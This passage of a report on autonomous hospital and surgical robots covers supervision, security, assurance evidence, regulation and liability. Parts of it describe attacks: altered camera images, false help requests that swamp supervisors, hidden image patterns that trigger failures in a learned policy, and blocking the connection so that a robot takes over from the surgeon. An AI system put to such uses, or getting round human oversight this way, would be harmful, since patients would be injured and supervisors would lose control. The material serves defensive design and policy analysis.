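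Cutting power to a robot that walks or lifts can itself cause injury. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a power cut may release a load, and that freezing a legged robot in mid-step may make it fall. Sabouri cites research in which robots that fell without control hit the ground about three times as fast as those that lowered themselves. A humanoid helping a patient out of bed would have to lower the patient before shutting down, which requires working motors and a controller the attacker hasn't reached. *Physical AI* recommends a ranked list of emergency responses, so that the robot can use one that doesn't depend on the failed parts.

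A supervisor's ability to stop a compromised robot also depends on where the supervisor is. A nurse beside the robot can press a stop button on its body, but a supervisor two floors away has to send the command over a network, possibly the one the attacker is using. Engineers can design the robot to stop whenever it loses a regular signal from the supervisor, but then anyone who blocks the signal can stop it too. An unexpected stop may be acceptable for a cart carrying clean sheets, but not for a robot in the middle of an operation.

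A visitor or a cleaner can press the stop button on a delivery cart as well as a nurse can, so the need for a stop is a reason to have people nearby, but not to have a clinician in charge. In surgery, the person who stops the robot also has to deal with an open wound, which takes a surgeon.

### The supervisor's connection as a way in

Supervision also requires equipment, messages and user accounts that an attacker could target. In Zhang and colleagues' diagram of the RAVEN II, an attacker can alter commands in two places under teleoperation: between the surgeon's console and the control computer, and between the control computer and the robot. When the robot works autonomously, only the connection between the control computer and the robot remains. The readings that the robot sends back are vulnerable either way. The table extends this comparison to other parts of the system:

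| What an attacker could target | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Independent operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering commands from a console | Throughout | During a takeover | No |
| Commands from the control computer to the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The robot's sensor readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Video shown to a clinician | Yes | Yes, unless the clinician watches directly | Only if someone on call uses it |
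| A learned policy | No | If the robot has one | If the robot has one |
| A server that assigns tasks | Rarely | Sometimes | Often |

Some targets are easier to protect than others, so counting them doesn't show which arrangement is safest. Encryption can protect the connection from the console with little overhead, but nobody seems to have an equally good defence for a learned policy. A well-protected teleoperated robot may therefore be more secure than an independent one, despite its additional connection.

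Human supervision adds little risk of attack if the clinician stands beside the robot with a wired button. A distant supervisor needs video from the robot and a way to send commands back. Jin and colleagues note that remote surgery is moving from leased private lines to commercial 5G and fibre networks, which put the robot's control on shared infrastructure.

Such connections cause problems even without an attack. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (2026) cites a test over 2,000 km in which losing 3% to 7% of data packets could corrupt the images and distract the operators. A surgeon who is used to occasional bad images may mistake an attack for another network problem.

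An attacker can also target the supervisor. Sabouri's survey covers attacks on operators who wear virtual-reality headsets, including attacks that make them feel sick or show them false information. A simpler method would be to trick a supervisor into giving away a password, much as intruders tricked employees at Intuitive. If that supervisor can control 20 robots, the stolen password might give the attacker control of all 20.

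### Handover during an attack

Supporters of greater independence can reply that a robot with no autonomy can do nothing when an attacker cuts its connection. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) argues that if a remotely driven car has no automation on board, nothing can keep driving it safely once the connection is lost, and braking immediately may be dangerous. Holding a surgical arm still for a few seconds is usually safer than stopping a car on a motorway, but the arm can't stay still indefinitely while a patient is under anaesthetic.

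Engineers have tried various ways to handle a lost connection. In *A Digital Twin for Telesurgery under Intermittent Communication*, Wang, Barragan and colleagues (2024) kept the robot still during an outage while the operator steered a simulated copy of the instruments, shown over the last camera image. When the connection returned, the robot repeated the operator's recorded movements at double speed.

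Eight engineering students used this system to move pegs on a board. Outages averaged 0.8 seconds and the periods between them 3.2 seconds, so the connection was down about 20% of the time. The students finished 23% faster than when the controls locked during each outage. The robot never chose an action itself, which keeps the surgeon in charge. However, Wang and colleagues designed the method for short outages and fairly still scenes. Living tissue may move during an outage, and the recorded movements could then be wrong.

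The robot arm in *Prompt2Auto* (2025) is more independent. When it detects a lost connection or a long delay, it continues the task by itself. This prevents an interruption and may be the best response to an ordinary network fault if the robot performs the task reliably.

But an attacker may want the robot to take over. If it does so whenever the connection fails, anyone who can block the connection can remove the surgeon and then exploit the robot's less capable automatic control. Sabouri treats this as an unsolved research problem. A transfer of control away from a struggling operator should be gradual, keep the robot stable and let the operator take back control later. An attacker should not be able to trigger the transfer to remove the operator.

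An attacker can also force handovers in the other direction, by sending the supervisor false requests for help. In the earlier example of six delivery robots, the supervisor received 12 requests an hour and could handle 20. Eight false requests an hour would use up all the supervisor's spare time, and the wait for real requests would keep growing. A supervisor of several robots is therefore easier to overwhelm than a surgeon who watches one.

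The danger is smaller if a robot that loses its connection is allowed to do less than usual. A surgical robot might be allowed to hold still, or to withdraw an instrument when the path is clear, but not to begin a cut. An attacker who blocked the connection would then cause a delay, but would not leave the robot free to cut without supervision. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) similarly requires a robot to stay in a safe state and alert the operator if a transfer of control to a human fails.

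Even a safe state may last only briefly. *Physical AI* recommends a safe waiting behaviour for any robot whose handover takes longer than the remaining safety margin. If a patient can safely wait only 30 seconds, a surgeon who needs a minute to reach the console can't be the only protection.

### Protection with or without a supervisor

The risk of attack is a good reason to keep a surgeon close to a surgical robot, mainly because someone has to treat the patient after the robot stops. It is a weaker reason to have a clinician watch from another room, because the video and the stop command may both pass through the system under attack. It hardly justifies having a clinician supervise delivery carts. Some protective measures work with or without supervision, and a hospital should have them in place before relying on a person to notice an attack.

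An independent stop is one of these measures, since a surgeon or a passer-by can use it. A simple electronic circuit could also trigger it, for example by cutting the power when a joint moves too fast. The circuit should have its own sensor and no network connection, so that an intruder in the main computer can't feed it false readings or switch it off. Robots that could drop a patient would need a way to lower the patient safely instead of cutting the power.

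Physical limits on speed, force and reach reduce the damage an intruder can do. Sabouri gives the example of a 50 kg robot moving at 3 metres per second, which has 225 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 50 × 3²). That is about as much as a 15 kg weight dropped from 1.5 metres. At 1 metre per second, the same robot has 25 joules. An intruder can't make it exceed that speed on level ground if its motors and gears can't drive it faster. A mechanical block can limit an arm's reach in the same way.

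Software limits are weaker because an intruder may be able to change them, but they can help against false commands. When altered commands demanded too much of the RAVEN II's motors, its software limited the current and the arms slowed. Bonaci and colleagues also recommended capping how many commands a robot processes each second, so that a burst can't make it lurch. Neither kind of limit can make surgery safe by itself, because an arm that can cut diseased bowel can also cut the healthy artery next to it.

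A hospital can make it harder for an intruder to reach its robots by keeping them off the network used by office computers and visitors' phones. CISA recommends that equipment send out the data other systems need without giving those systems permanent access to the equipment. It also suggests asking suppliers whether a product can work without a constant connection to their servers. Without that connection, however, the maker may be unable to diagnose a fault remotely, so repairs could take longer.

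A hospital can also limit how many robots one server commands. An intruder who takes over a server directing 30 carts controls all 30, but if three servers direct ten each, one break-in affects only ten. Splitting the carts this way limits the damage only if the servers have different passwords and the carts can't infect each other. According to Sabouri, Unitree built the same encryption key into many of its robots, while Boston Dynamics gives each of its Spot robots a different one.

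Sabouri proposes, as research goals, that an infection should spread to no more than one other robot within 30 seconds, and that defenders should isolate the infected robot within 10 seconds of detecting the infection. The survey describes current defences for fleets as inadequate. More servers also mean more software to update. A hospital that already struggles to update one server might be less secure with three, especially if all of them run the same outdated version.

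## The evidence needed before supervision is reduced

Assuring a robot means giving good reasons to believe that it is safe enough for a particular use. While a clinician watches the robot, part of the assurance can depend on the clinician catching its errors. If the clinician leaves, the robot or its other safeguards must handle them. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) draws this conclusion for robots on nuclear sites, where those responsible must explain how the robot handles failures without human intervention.

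### How many successes are enough

A run of successes is the most direct evidence, but the run has to be very long. Suppose a robot fails in a proportion p of operations. The chance that it completes n operations without failing is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually rule out any failure rate that would make such a run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that remains plausible, called the 95% upper bound:

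p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For the eight gallbladders on which SRT-H succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate is 31%. The true rate may be much lower, but eight successes are too few to show that. Counting the robot's 136 separate tasks instead gives a bound of 2.2% per task, but each operation has 17 tasks, so the bound on the chance that something goes wrong in an operation is still 31%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed, with no failure |
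|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails in fewer than one in 1,000 operations takes 2,995 operations without a failure. A hospital that did ten a week would need nearly six years to do that many, and a single failure would raise the total needed to about 4,740. Even a robot that fails only once in 10,000 operations has just a 74% chance of completing 2,995 without a failure.

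A supervisor makes the same standard much easier to demonstrate. Suppose the hospital wants errors to harm fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. It can meet that target if the robot errs in fewer than 1 operation in 100 and the surgeon misses fewer than 1 error in 10. Demonstrating the robot's error rate takes 299 operations without an error, and demonstrating the surgeon's miss rate takes 29 errors that are all caught. Researchers can stage those errors in a simulator. The total is 328 trials, compared with 2,995 without a supervisor.

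This comparison slightly overstates how well the supervising surgeon catches errors. Surgeons may be more alert in a test than in routine work, and the staged errors have to be as hard to spot as the robot's real ones. Also, two 95% bounds used together guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold.

Hospitals can use supervised operations to estimate how often a robot would fail alone if they count an operation as a failure whenever the surgeon steps in. This failure rate will be somewhat too high, because surgeons sometimes intervene when the robot would have recovered. The overestimate is acceptable because hospitals can collect this evidence without letting a robot operate on patients unsupervised.

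### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that the operations are independent and similar to the ones the robot will do later. Both assumptions are doubtful even without an attacker. The SRT-H study left out organs with unusual anatomy, so its results are little evidence of how the robot would do on patients who have it. Simulated trials can mislead in the same way. The AI that steered a guidewire did far worse in a physical model than in simulation.

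The assumptions do not hold against an attacker, who can choose the case. A learned policy might fail whenever a certain pattern appears in the camera image. If the pattern occurs by chance once in a billion operations, 2,995 successes will almost certainly not reveal the flaw, but an attacker who knows the pattern can insert it into every operation. Failures are also no longer independent, because one attack can reach every robot with the same software.

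FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), guidance for manufacturers, takes a similar view. The agency considers it impossible to estimate the likelihood of a security incident from historical data or modelling, so it asks makers to assess exploitability instead, meaning how readily someone could use a weakness. A maker therefore needs counts of successes and failures as evidence about accidents, and the results of deliberate break-in attempts as evidence about attacks. If testers fail to break in, that result is harder to interpret than the accident counts because it covers only the methods they tried.

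### A safety case for clipping and cutting

A safety case brings this evidence together in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes its parts as a top claim, usually divided into smaller claims, and arguments that connect those claims to the evidence. The same paper says the FDA favours safety cases for medical devices. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) published guidance on them, TIR38, in 2019 (cited in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, 2024).

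Suppose a robot clips and cuts the two tubes during a gallbladder removal while a surgeon watches every movement. The maker wants the robot to pause for the surgeon's approval before it closes each of the six clips and makes each of the two cuts. Between these eight pauses, the surgeon could do other work in the operating room. The main claim might be that patients come to harm no more often than when a surgeon watches throughout.

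The argument starts from the intended use, which states who the patients are, what the robot does and where the surgeon will be. The maker could exclude patients whose artery crosses the duct, but someone would have to recognise them before the robot starts. The intended use also has to describe the network. The FDA advises makers to treat hospital networks as hostile and to assume that an attacker can alter, drop and replay messages, so the maker can't rely on the hospital's firewall alone.

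Next come the hazards. The FDA recommends a safety assessment and a separate security assessment, since the same injury can have an accidental or a deliberate cause:

| Hazard | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clip closes on the wrong tube | The policy confuses two crossing tubes | An intruder alters the camera image | The surgeon checks a video feed that bypasses the robot's computer, then presses a wired button |
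| The robot pulls too hard | A force sensor drifts | An intruder sends false motor commands | A separate circuit limits the motors |
| The robot stops with an instrument in the patient | A motor overheats | An intruder keeps triggering the stop | The surgeon releases the instrument by hand and finishes without the robot |
| A vessel tears between pauses | The tissue is fragile | An intruder makes the arm jump | A surgeon in the room can reach the patient at once |

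Some of these controls have precedents. The FDA recommends a physical action, such as pressing a switch, to authorise commands that could cause harm if they came from the wrong source. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017) describes the ACROBOT, which keeps its movements within a set volume, and the Precision Freehand Sculptor, which retracts its blade near prohibited areas.

Security and safety controls can also interfere with each other. The FDA warns that a measure against one kind of risk may introduce the other. A password screen on the console would keep out intruders, but it could delay a surgeon who needs to take over during bleeding.

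Research on nuclear robots helps show which controls a maker can justify today. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (2023) found that existing methods of analysing hazards still work for a robot with autonomy. They fall short when the autonomy itself is supposed to prevent the accident. In the gallbladder example, engineers can test the motor-limiting circuit without understanding the neural network. If the maker relies on the network to tell the duct from the artery, the safety case needs thousands of successes or a new kind of evidence. For now, the surgeon's approval fills that gap, so the hospital does not save as much time as it could.

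Each control needs its own evidence. To test the approvals, surgeons could review clips that researchers had deliberately misplaced, including some with altered images. Engineers could test the circuit by having the main computer send the most dangerous commands it can. The team could rehearse a torn vessel and time how long the surgeon takes to reach the patient. Security specialists would try to break in. If they succeed, the maker should not dismiss the weakness as too difficult for a real attacker to exploit, because the FDA expects attacks to become easier over a device's life.

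The maker has to keep checking the case for reduced supervision once the robot is in use. Suppose the maker claims that the robot misplaces a clip in fewer than 1 operation in 100, and surgeons reject a misplaced clip in three of the first 50 operations. If the claim were true, there would be a less than 1.4% chance of three or more such operations in 50. The maker should then restore continuous supervision until it finds out why the clips were misplaced. It also has to watch for newly discovered weaknesses in the robot's software, which can undermine the case even if the robot has worked perfectly in every operation.

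### Technical standards

Several standards cover parts of this work. ISO 14971 sets out how makers of medical devices should manage safety risks, but leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable. AAMI TIR57 and ANSI/AAMI SW96 cover security risks and how to connect the security and safety assessments. IEC 81001-5-1 covers how to develop and maintain secure health software, and the FDA names it as one framework that makers may follow. IEC 80601-2-77, first published in 2019, sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of surgical robots. The FDA guidance also refers to IEC TR 80001-2-9 on security assurance cases, which apply the same structure of claims and evidence to protection against attack.

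Standards bodies revise these documents, and the FDA refers makers to its database for the editions it currently recognises. US law fixes the edition in one case. The rules on makers' quality systems have incorporated the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 since 2 February 2026.

### Rules in the United States

A maker can bring a surgical robot to the US market by three main routes. In a 510(k) submission, the maker shows that the robot is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for devices with low or moderate risk and no such predecessor. Premarket approval, for the riskiest devices, requires the maker to demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly. A robot that works without a surgeon watching may have no suitable predecessor, so it would probably need to go through De Novo or premarket approval.

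The published evidence for existing robots is thin. *Clinical Evaluation of Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Coste, Barbot and Chevalier, 2024) reviewed ten robots on the market that use AI and work with a surgeon. All those with US clearance were cleared through the 510(k) route. Two of the robots had no scientific publications, and only six of the 30 studies analysed involved more than one hospital. Most of the studies that tested the AI itself were preclinical or involved very few patients. This may be tolerable while a surgeon controls the instrument or guides it by hand, but it is a poor basis for removing the surgeon.

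Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has imposed cybersecurity duties on makers who submit a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to an attack. The FDA counts a device with a USB port for servicing as able to connect, so the section should cover most new surgical robots. The maker must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses after the sale, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components.

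The latest FDA guidance on these duties dates from 3 February 2026. *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency reissued it to match the new quality-system rules. Unlike the guidance, section 524B is binding.

A cart that only carries supplies is probably not a medical device, in which case section 524B would not apply to it. The robots that most often work without supervision may therefore be subject to the weakest legal requirements on security. The flaws in the TUG server show that this matters. A hospital can compensate by writing section 524B's requirements into the purchase contract.

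### Rules in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts devices into classes by risk. Devices in all but the lowest class, and some within it, need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check devices. Coste and colleagues found that all four teleoperated robots in their review were in Class IIb, the second-highest class. The regulation also requires makers to take information security into account when they design software.

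Medical robots that use AI will also have to comply with the AI Act. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* that an AI system counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and a notified body must assess the device. Industry groups wanted the AI requirements moved into the medical device rules alone, but lawmakers kept both sets of rules.

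Makers can certify some Class I devices themselves, and AI in those devices may not be covered by the high-risk rules, even if it moves an instrument inside a patient. The review by Coste and colleagues reported that the Maestro, Moon Surgical's robot for assisting in keyhole surgery, was in Class I.

Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. It covers attacks on training data and misleading inputs, such as the altered camera images that made surgical policies fail in laboratory tests. It does not set an acceptable failure rate.

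Neither article applies to medical robots yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the deadline for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*). A robot on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities, which may include robots in public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

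The Omnibus also treats carts and surgical robots differently. It moved machinery, such as carts, to a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 15 don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For medical devices, such as surgical robots, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to decide which AI Act duties it can limit because the MDR already gives equal or better protection.

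The MDR may change, though the current proposals are not yet law. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* describes a Commission proposal to replace five-yearly certificate renewal with risk-based reviews and to accept more evidence from computer simulation. The gap between simulated and physical results in the guidewire experiment is a reason to be careful about accepting more simulated evidence. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee wants to remove duplicate AI duties and add rules on human oversight of high-risk devices in hospitals.

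### Whether the law requires a supervisor

None of these rules requires a clinician to watch a medical robot continuously. *Article 14* of the EU AI Act comes closest, requiring a design that lets people "effectively" oversee the robot during use to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the robot's autonomy and the setting, so a robot with a blade needs stricter measures than a robotic laundry cart.

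The people who oversee the system must be able to override its output and stop it, and they must stay alert to automation bias. *Article 14* requires the stop to halt the system "in a safe state". Cutting the power to a robot that is lifting a patient might not satisfy this requirement. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also calls for built-in limits, where appropriate, that the system can't override.

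Article 26(2) of the Act also requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 14 human oversight deployer requirements* interprets this as an obligation to name staff. But the named person does not have to be a clinician, stand beside the robot or watch only one robot. A technician who oversees six robots from another floor could in principle meet the requirement, provided the maker and the hospital can show that this oversight works.

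*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Lawmakers did not write a similar rule for surgical robots.

Like EU law, US device law has no general rule that a human must supervise a robot. The FDA judges each device for its intended use, so a maker whose robot was cleared to work while a surgeon watches can't assume that the clearance covers the same robot when the surgeon is elsewhere. A maker can therefore reduce supervision in either place if it justifies the design, though in the EU someone must still be able to oversee and stop the robot.

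### Quick patches and careful tests

Safety and security conflict when software needs a patch, a small update that fixes a weakness. Without the patch, the robot is open to attack, but installing it makes the robot slightly different from the one that passed the tests. If every change restarted the count of successes and patches came monthly, hospitals would together need to do about 100 operations a day to reach 2,995 before the next patch.

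US law requires device makers to fix known unacceptable security weaknesses on a regular cycle that they can justify, and to fix critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks "as soon as possible". The FDA gives a surgical robot as an example of a device whose higher risk may affect the length of the cycle. It adds that a simple connected thermometer may also need attention, because an attacker could use it to reach other devices.

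Some changes to a device may need a new submission to the FDA. For security, the agency lists changes to encryption, identity checks, connections and the update system. It considers a change to an algorithm unlikely to affect security if the software's structure and connections stay the same. For safety, however, retraining a learned policy can matter more than adding encryption, because it may change how the robot moves in every operation. The surgical policy that researchers retrained to resist attacks, for example, became much worse at its ordinary task.

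Makers can ease the conflict by keeping the parts separate. If the software that handles the network can't alter the policy or the limits on force, the maker needs evidence from fewer new operations after patching it. The maker can replay recorded operations and check that the patched robot would issue the same commands at the same times. Separate circuits also help, because updating the main computer doesn't change them.

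A pre-agreed plan, which the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, can also save time. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results it will accept. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time. Moon Surgical has such a plan for its camera-steering software. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, after Coste and colleagues had written about the draft. A plan suits gradual improvements that a maker can foresee, but it can't cover a repair for a weakness nobody has found yet.

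In an emergency, a hospital may have to choose between running a robot unpatched and installing a patch that has not been tested enough. It can often avoid both risks by disconnecting the robot from the network while the maker tests the patch. If the robot needs the connection, the hospital can bring back continuous supervision or do the work by hand, provided it still has the staff.

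## Who answers for harm

A robot that has passed every test can still injure a patient, who will then want to know who answers for the injury. That could mean who caused it, who is to blame, who is liable to pay, or who must explain what happened. Blame requires a fault such as carelessness, but the law can make a company pay even if it did nothing careless. Accountability includes the duty to explain and any payment or punishment that follows.

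*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from two duties to explain, one that people owe each other and one that public bodies owe citizens. It adds "active responsibility", the duty to prevent harm. A hospital engineer has that duty long before anybody is hurt. These duties can fall on different people.

### The same cut under three arrangements

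Suppose a robot removing a gallbladder cuts the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the bowel, instead of the small duct that leads to the gallbladder. Bile leaks into the abdomen, and the patient needs a second operation.

Under teleoperation, the surgeon mistook one duct for the other and steered the scissors to it. Under supervised autonomy, the robot chose where to cut and the surgeon watched without stopping it. Under independent operation, the robot worked with only a surgeon on call. The table lists what each party would answer for:

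| | Teleoperation | Supervised autonomy | Independent operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | Making the cut, and misreading the anatomy if a careful surgeon would not have | Failing to stop the robot, if there was time to see the error and act | Choosing the robot for this patient, and responding when called |
| Nurse | Their own tasks, such as fitting the right instrument | The same, and speaking up about an error they noticed | The same, and watching only if the hospital assigned it and provided a stop |
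| Hospital | Letting only competent surgeons use the robot | Also giving the supervisor a clear view and enough time | Also deciding that nobody needed to watch |
| Maker | Faults in the equipment and missing warnings | Also the robot's choice of where to cut | Also claiming that the robot was safe unwatched |

As the robot becomes more independent, more of the responsibility moves from the surgeon to the hospital and the maker. The cut also becomes harder to explain. A surgeon who steered the scissors can say why the duct looked like the right one, but a supervisor can explain only why they didn't intervene. If the robot used a learned policy, even the maker may not know why it cut that duct.

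### The same cut after tampering

Suppose an attacker had shifted the camera image by a few millimetres, so that the scissors seemed to be on the small duct. The attacker is to blame under all three arrangements and owes the patient compensation. But the patient can't collect it from an unidentified attacker, so the claim will probably go to the hospital or the maker.

The teleoperating surgeon made the cut, but isn't to blame for trusting a convincing image. If the intruder had instead altered the commands on their way to the motors, the surgeon would not even have chosen the movement. The supervising surgeon also has a good excuse if the altered camera gave the only view of the duct. If the robot was working independently, there was no clinician to deceive, and the hospital and maker would have to explain why they let it rely on one camera.

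The maker would answer for a security weakness it should have fixed, and the hospital for failing to install a patch. A nurse might answer for giving away a password, though a convincing enough fake message could excuse that. The surgeon is the obvious suspect until an inquiry finds the tampering, after which most of the blame goes to people outside the operating room, whether the surgeon or the robot was in control.

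### The argument for a responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that making machines more independent can leave nobody to blame for harm. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who uses it as described takes over control and responsibility from the maker. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible.

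A machine that learns doesn't fit this division, because neither the maker nor the operator can predict everything it will do. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face cases in which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Requiring an expert to check every result would not help there. He argues that if every machine could have an expert, nobody would need the machine. That objection is weaker in an operating room, where the surgeon is present anyway and a robot can still save an assistant's time.

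Matthias's argument applies best to machines that continue to learn while in use. The gallbladder robot SRT-H finished its training before the experiment, so its designers could test the same network that would do the work. They couldn't predict every movement, but they could estimate how often it would fail. Matthias considers such statistics insufficient because they don't rule out an error in a particular case. That standard seems too strict for medicine. A surgeon who recommends an operation with a 1% complication rate can't predict which patients will have complications, but still answers for the recommendation.

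Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, makes a similar argument about autonomous weapons by ruling out each party that might be held responsible. The programmers may have warned of the weapon's limits, and they can't control what it chooses after it has learned from experience. The officer who deploys it accepts some risk, as with artillery that may miss, but blaming the officer becomes less fair the more the weapon chooses its own targets. The weapon can't be responsible either, because punishing it would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon would be unethical, since a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

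The argument is less convincing in a hospital, where the manager who approves the robot takes the officer's place. The manager can restrict the robot to one step of one operation and to patients with ordinary anatomy. A robot that can only clip and cut two tubes has much less choice than a weapon that selects its targets, so it is fairer to hold the manager responsible for deploying it.

Sparrow accepts that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for a while. He expects armies to drop the requirement, partly because enemies would target the communications it needs. He also points out that a person with the final say may depend on information from a computer, like a pilot whose display labels aircraft as friend or foe. A surgeon who approves a cut based on an altered image is in much the same position.

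### Replies to the argument

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that too many people are responsible, not too few. He defines responsibility as a duty to answer to others for what one did, even if one was not at fault. Someone has this duty if they caused a harm that they were obliged to guard against. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver did nothing wrong, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

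By this test, the patient with the cut duct could demand answers from the engineers who trained the robot, the managers who approved it and the surgeon who recommended it, if each contributed to the injury. But Kiener uses "responsibility" in a different sense from Matthias, whose gap concerns blame. That gap could remain even if ten people owe the patient an explanation. Kiener also accepts that having so many responsible people creates practical difficulties. For example, each could refer the patient to the next.

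Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office agree beforehand to answer for what an autonomous weapon does. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, would instead distribute responsibility through the military chain of command. A hospital could combine the two approaches by naming one doctor to explain any harm to the patient and keeping a record of who approved, maintained and used the robot.

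That doctor could fairly accept the duty to explain. Blaming the doctor for errors they couldn't prevent would be less fair, and it would do little to make the people who could prevent those errors more careful.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the problem is older than AI. In any large organisation, so many people may contribute to a harm that each has a reasonable excuse. They warn that widespread excuses weaken the incentive to be careful and may lead the public to look for a scapegoat. They propose designing the whole system, including the people and institutions, to respond to human reasons and suit human abilities.

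### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the blame often falls on the person who was supposed to be supervising it, even if they had little control over the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, this person protects the system's reputation.

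One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot shut off, as it was designed to, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the plane. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. Each could operate his own control stick without feeling what the other was doing. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them.

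In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Its test driver, much like a robot's supervisor, was supposed to watch the system and take over in an emergency, but video showed her looking down shortly before the collision. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Investigators later found that the car's software had misclassified the pedestrian. Uber's self-driving mode had also disabled a factory braking system that would probably have stopped the car in time.

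The driver's inattention was a failing, but Uber had given her the job of watching a machine that usually worked, and had removed a safeguard that didn't depend on her attention. The experiments on automation bias and slow reactions suggest that a hospital could make the same mistake with a surgeon.

Supervisors don't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of software errors. The technicians who operated it could not see the fault, and by the time the accidents became public, after months of inquiry, investigators had traced it to the manufacturer. Elish's comparison suggests that the supervisor most exposed to blame is one who, like a surgeon watching a robot on a screen, can see that something is wrong but lacks the information or time to correct it.

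Keeping a human in charge therefore ensures that there is someone to blame, but by Matthias's principle that person can fairly be held responsible only if they know what is happening and can change it. A surgeon who approves each cut while the robot stands still, using a camera that bypasses its computer, can fairly answer for the approval. It would be unfair to blame the cut on a surgeon who had half a second to stop a moving blade, or on a technician who was helping another robot at the time.

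Some recent professional rules partly address who answers for harm. In June 2025, the American Medical Association adopted a policy that clinical AI tools should give explanations that doctors can understand and act on. For a robot, that could mean displaying which tube it is about to cut and why, early enough for the surgeon to disagree. Oregon's 2025 House Bill 2748 prohibits AI systems from using titles such as "registered nurse". The law helps patients know whether a licensed person is caring for them, but it doesn't require a nurse to watch a robot.

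### Liability in the United States

An injured patient in the US can usually bring two kinds of claim. In a malpractice claim, the patient argues that a surgeon or hospital failed to meet the expected standard of care. In a product liability claim, the patient argues that the robot was defective or that the maker gave inadequate warnings. In both, the patient must prove that the failure or defect caused the injury.

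Both kinds of claim arose in *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, which the Washington Supreme Court decided in 2017. In 2008 a surgeon used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's prostate. He had done 80 to 100 of these operations by open surgery but only two with the robot, both under supervision. Experts testified that surgeons become confident with the robot after 150 to 250 operations.

Intuitive had advised surgeons to start with simple cases and to avoid patients who had a body mass index of 30 or more, or who had previously had surgery in the lower abdomen. Taylor's index was 39, and he had undergone three such operations. Because of Taylor's weight, the surgeon also didn't follow Intuitive's advice to tilt him steeply head down. During the operation, Taylor's rectum tore. He suffered lasting injuries and died about four years later.

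The surgeon and the hospital settled before trial, and the jury found in favour of Intuitive. The Washington Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 (Associated Press, 2017) to order a new trial because the judge hadn't told the jury that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The majority reasoned that the hospital decides which surgeons may use the robot and can't set suitable requirements without knowing the risks.

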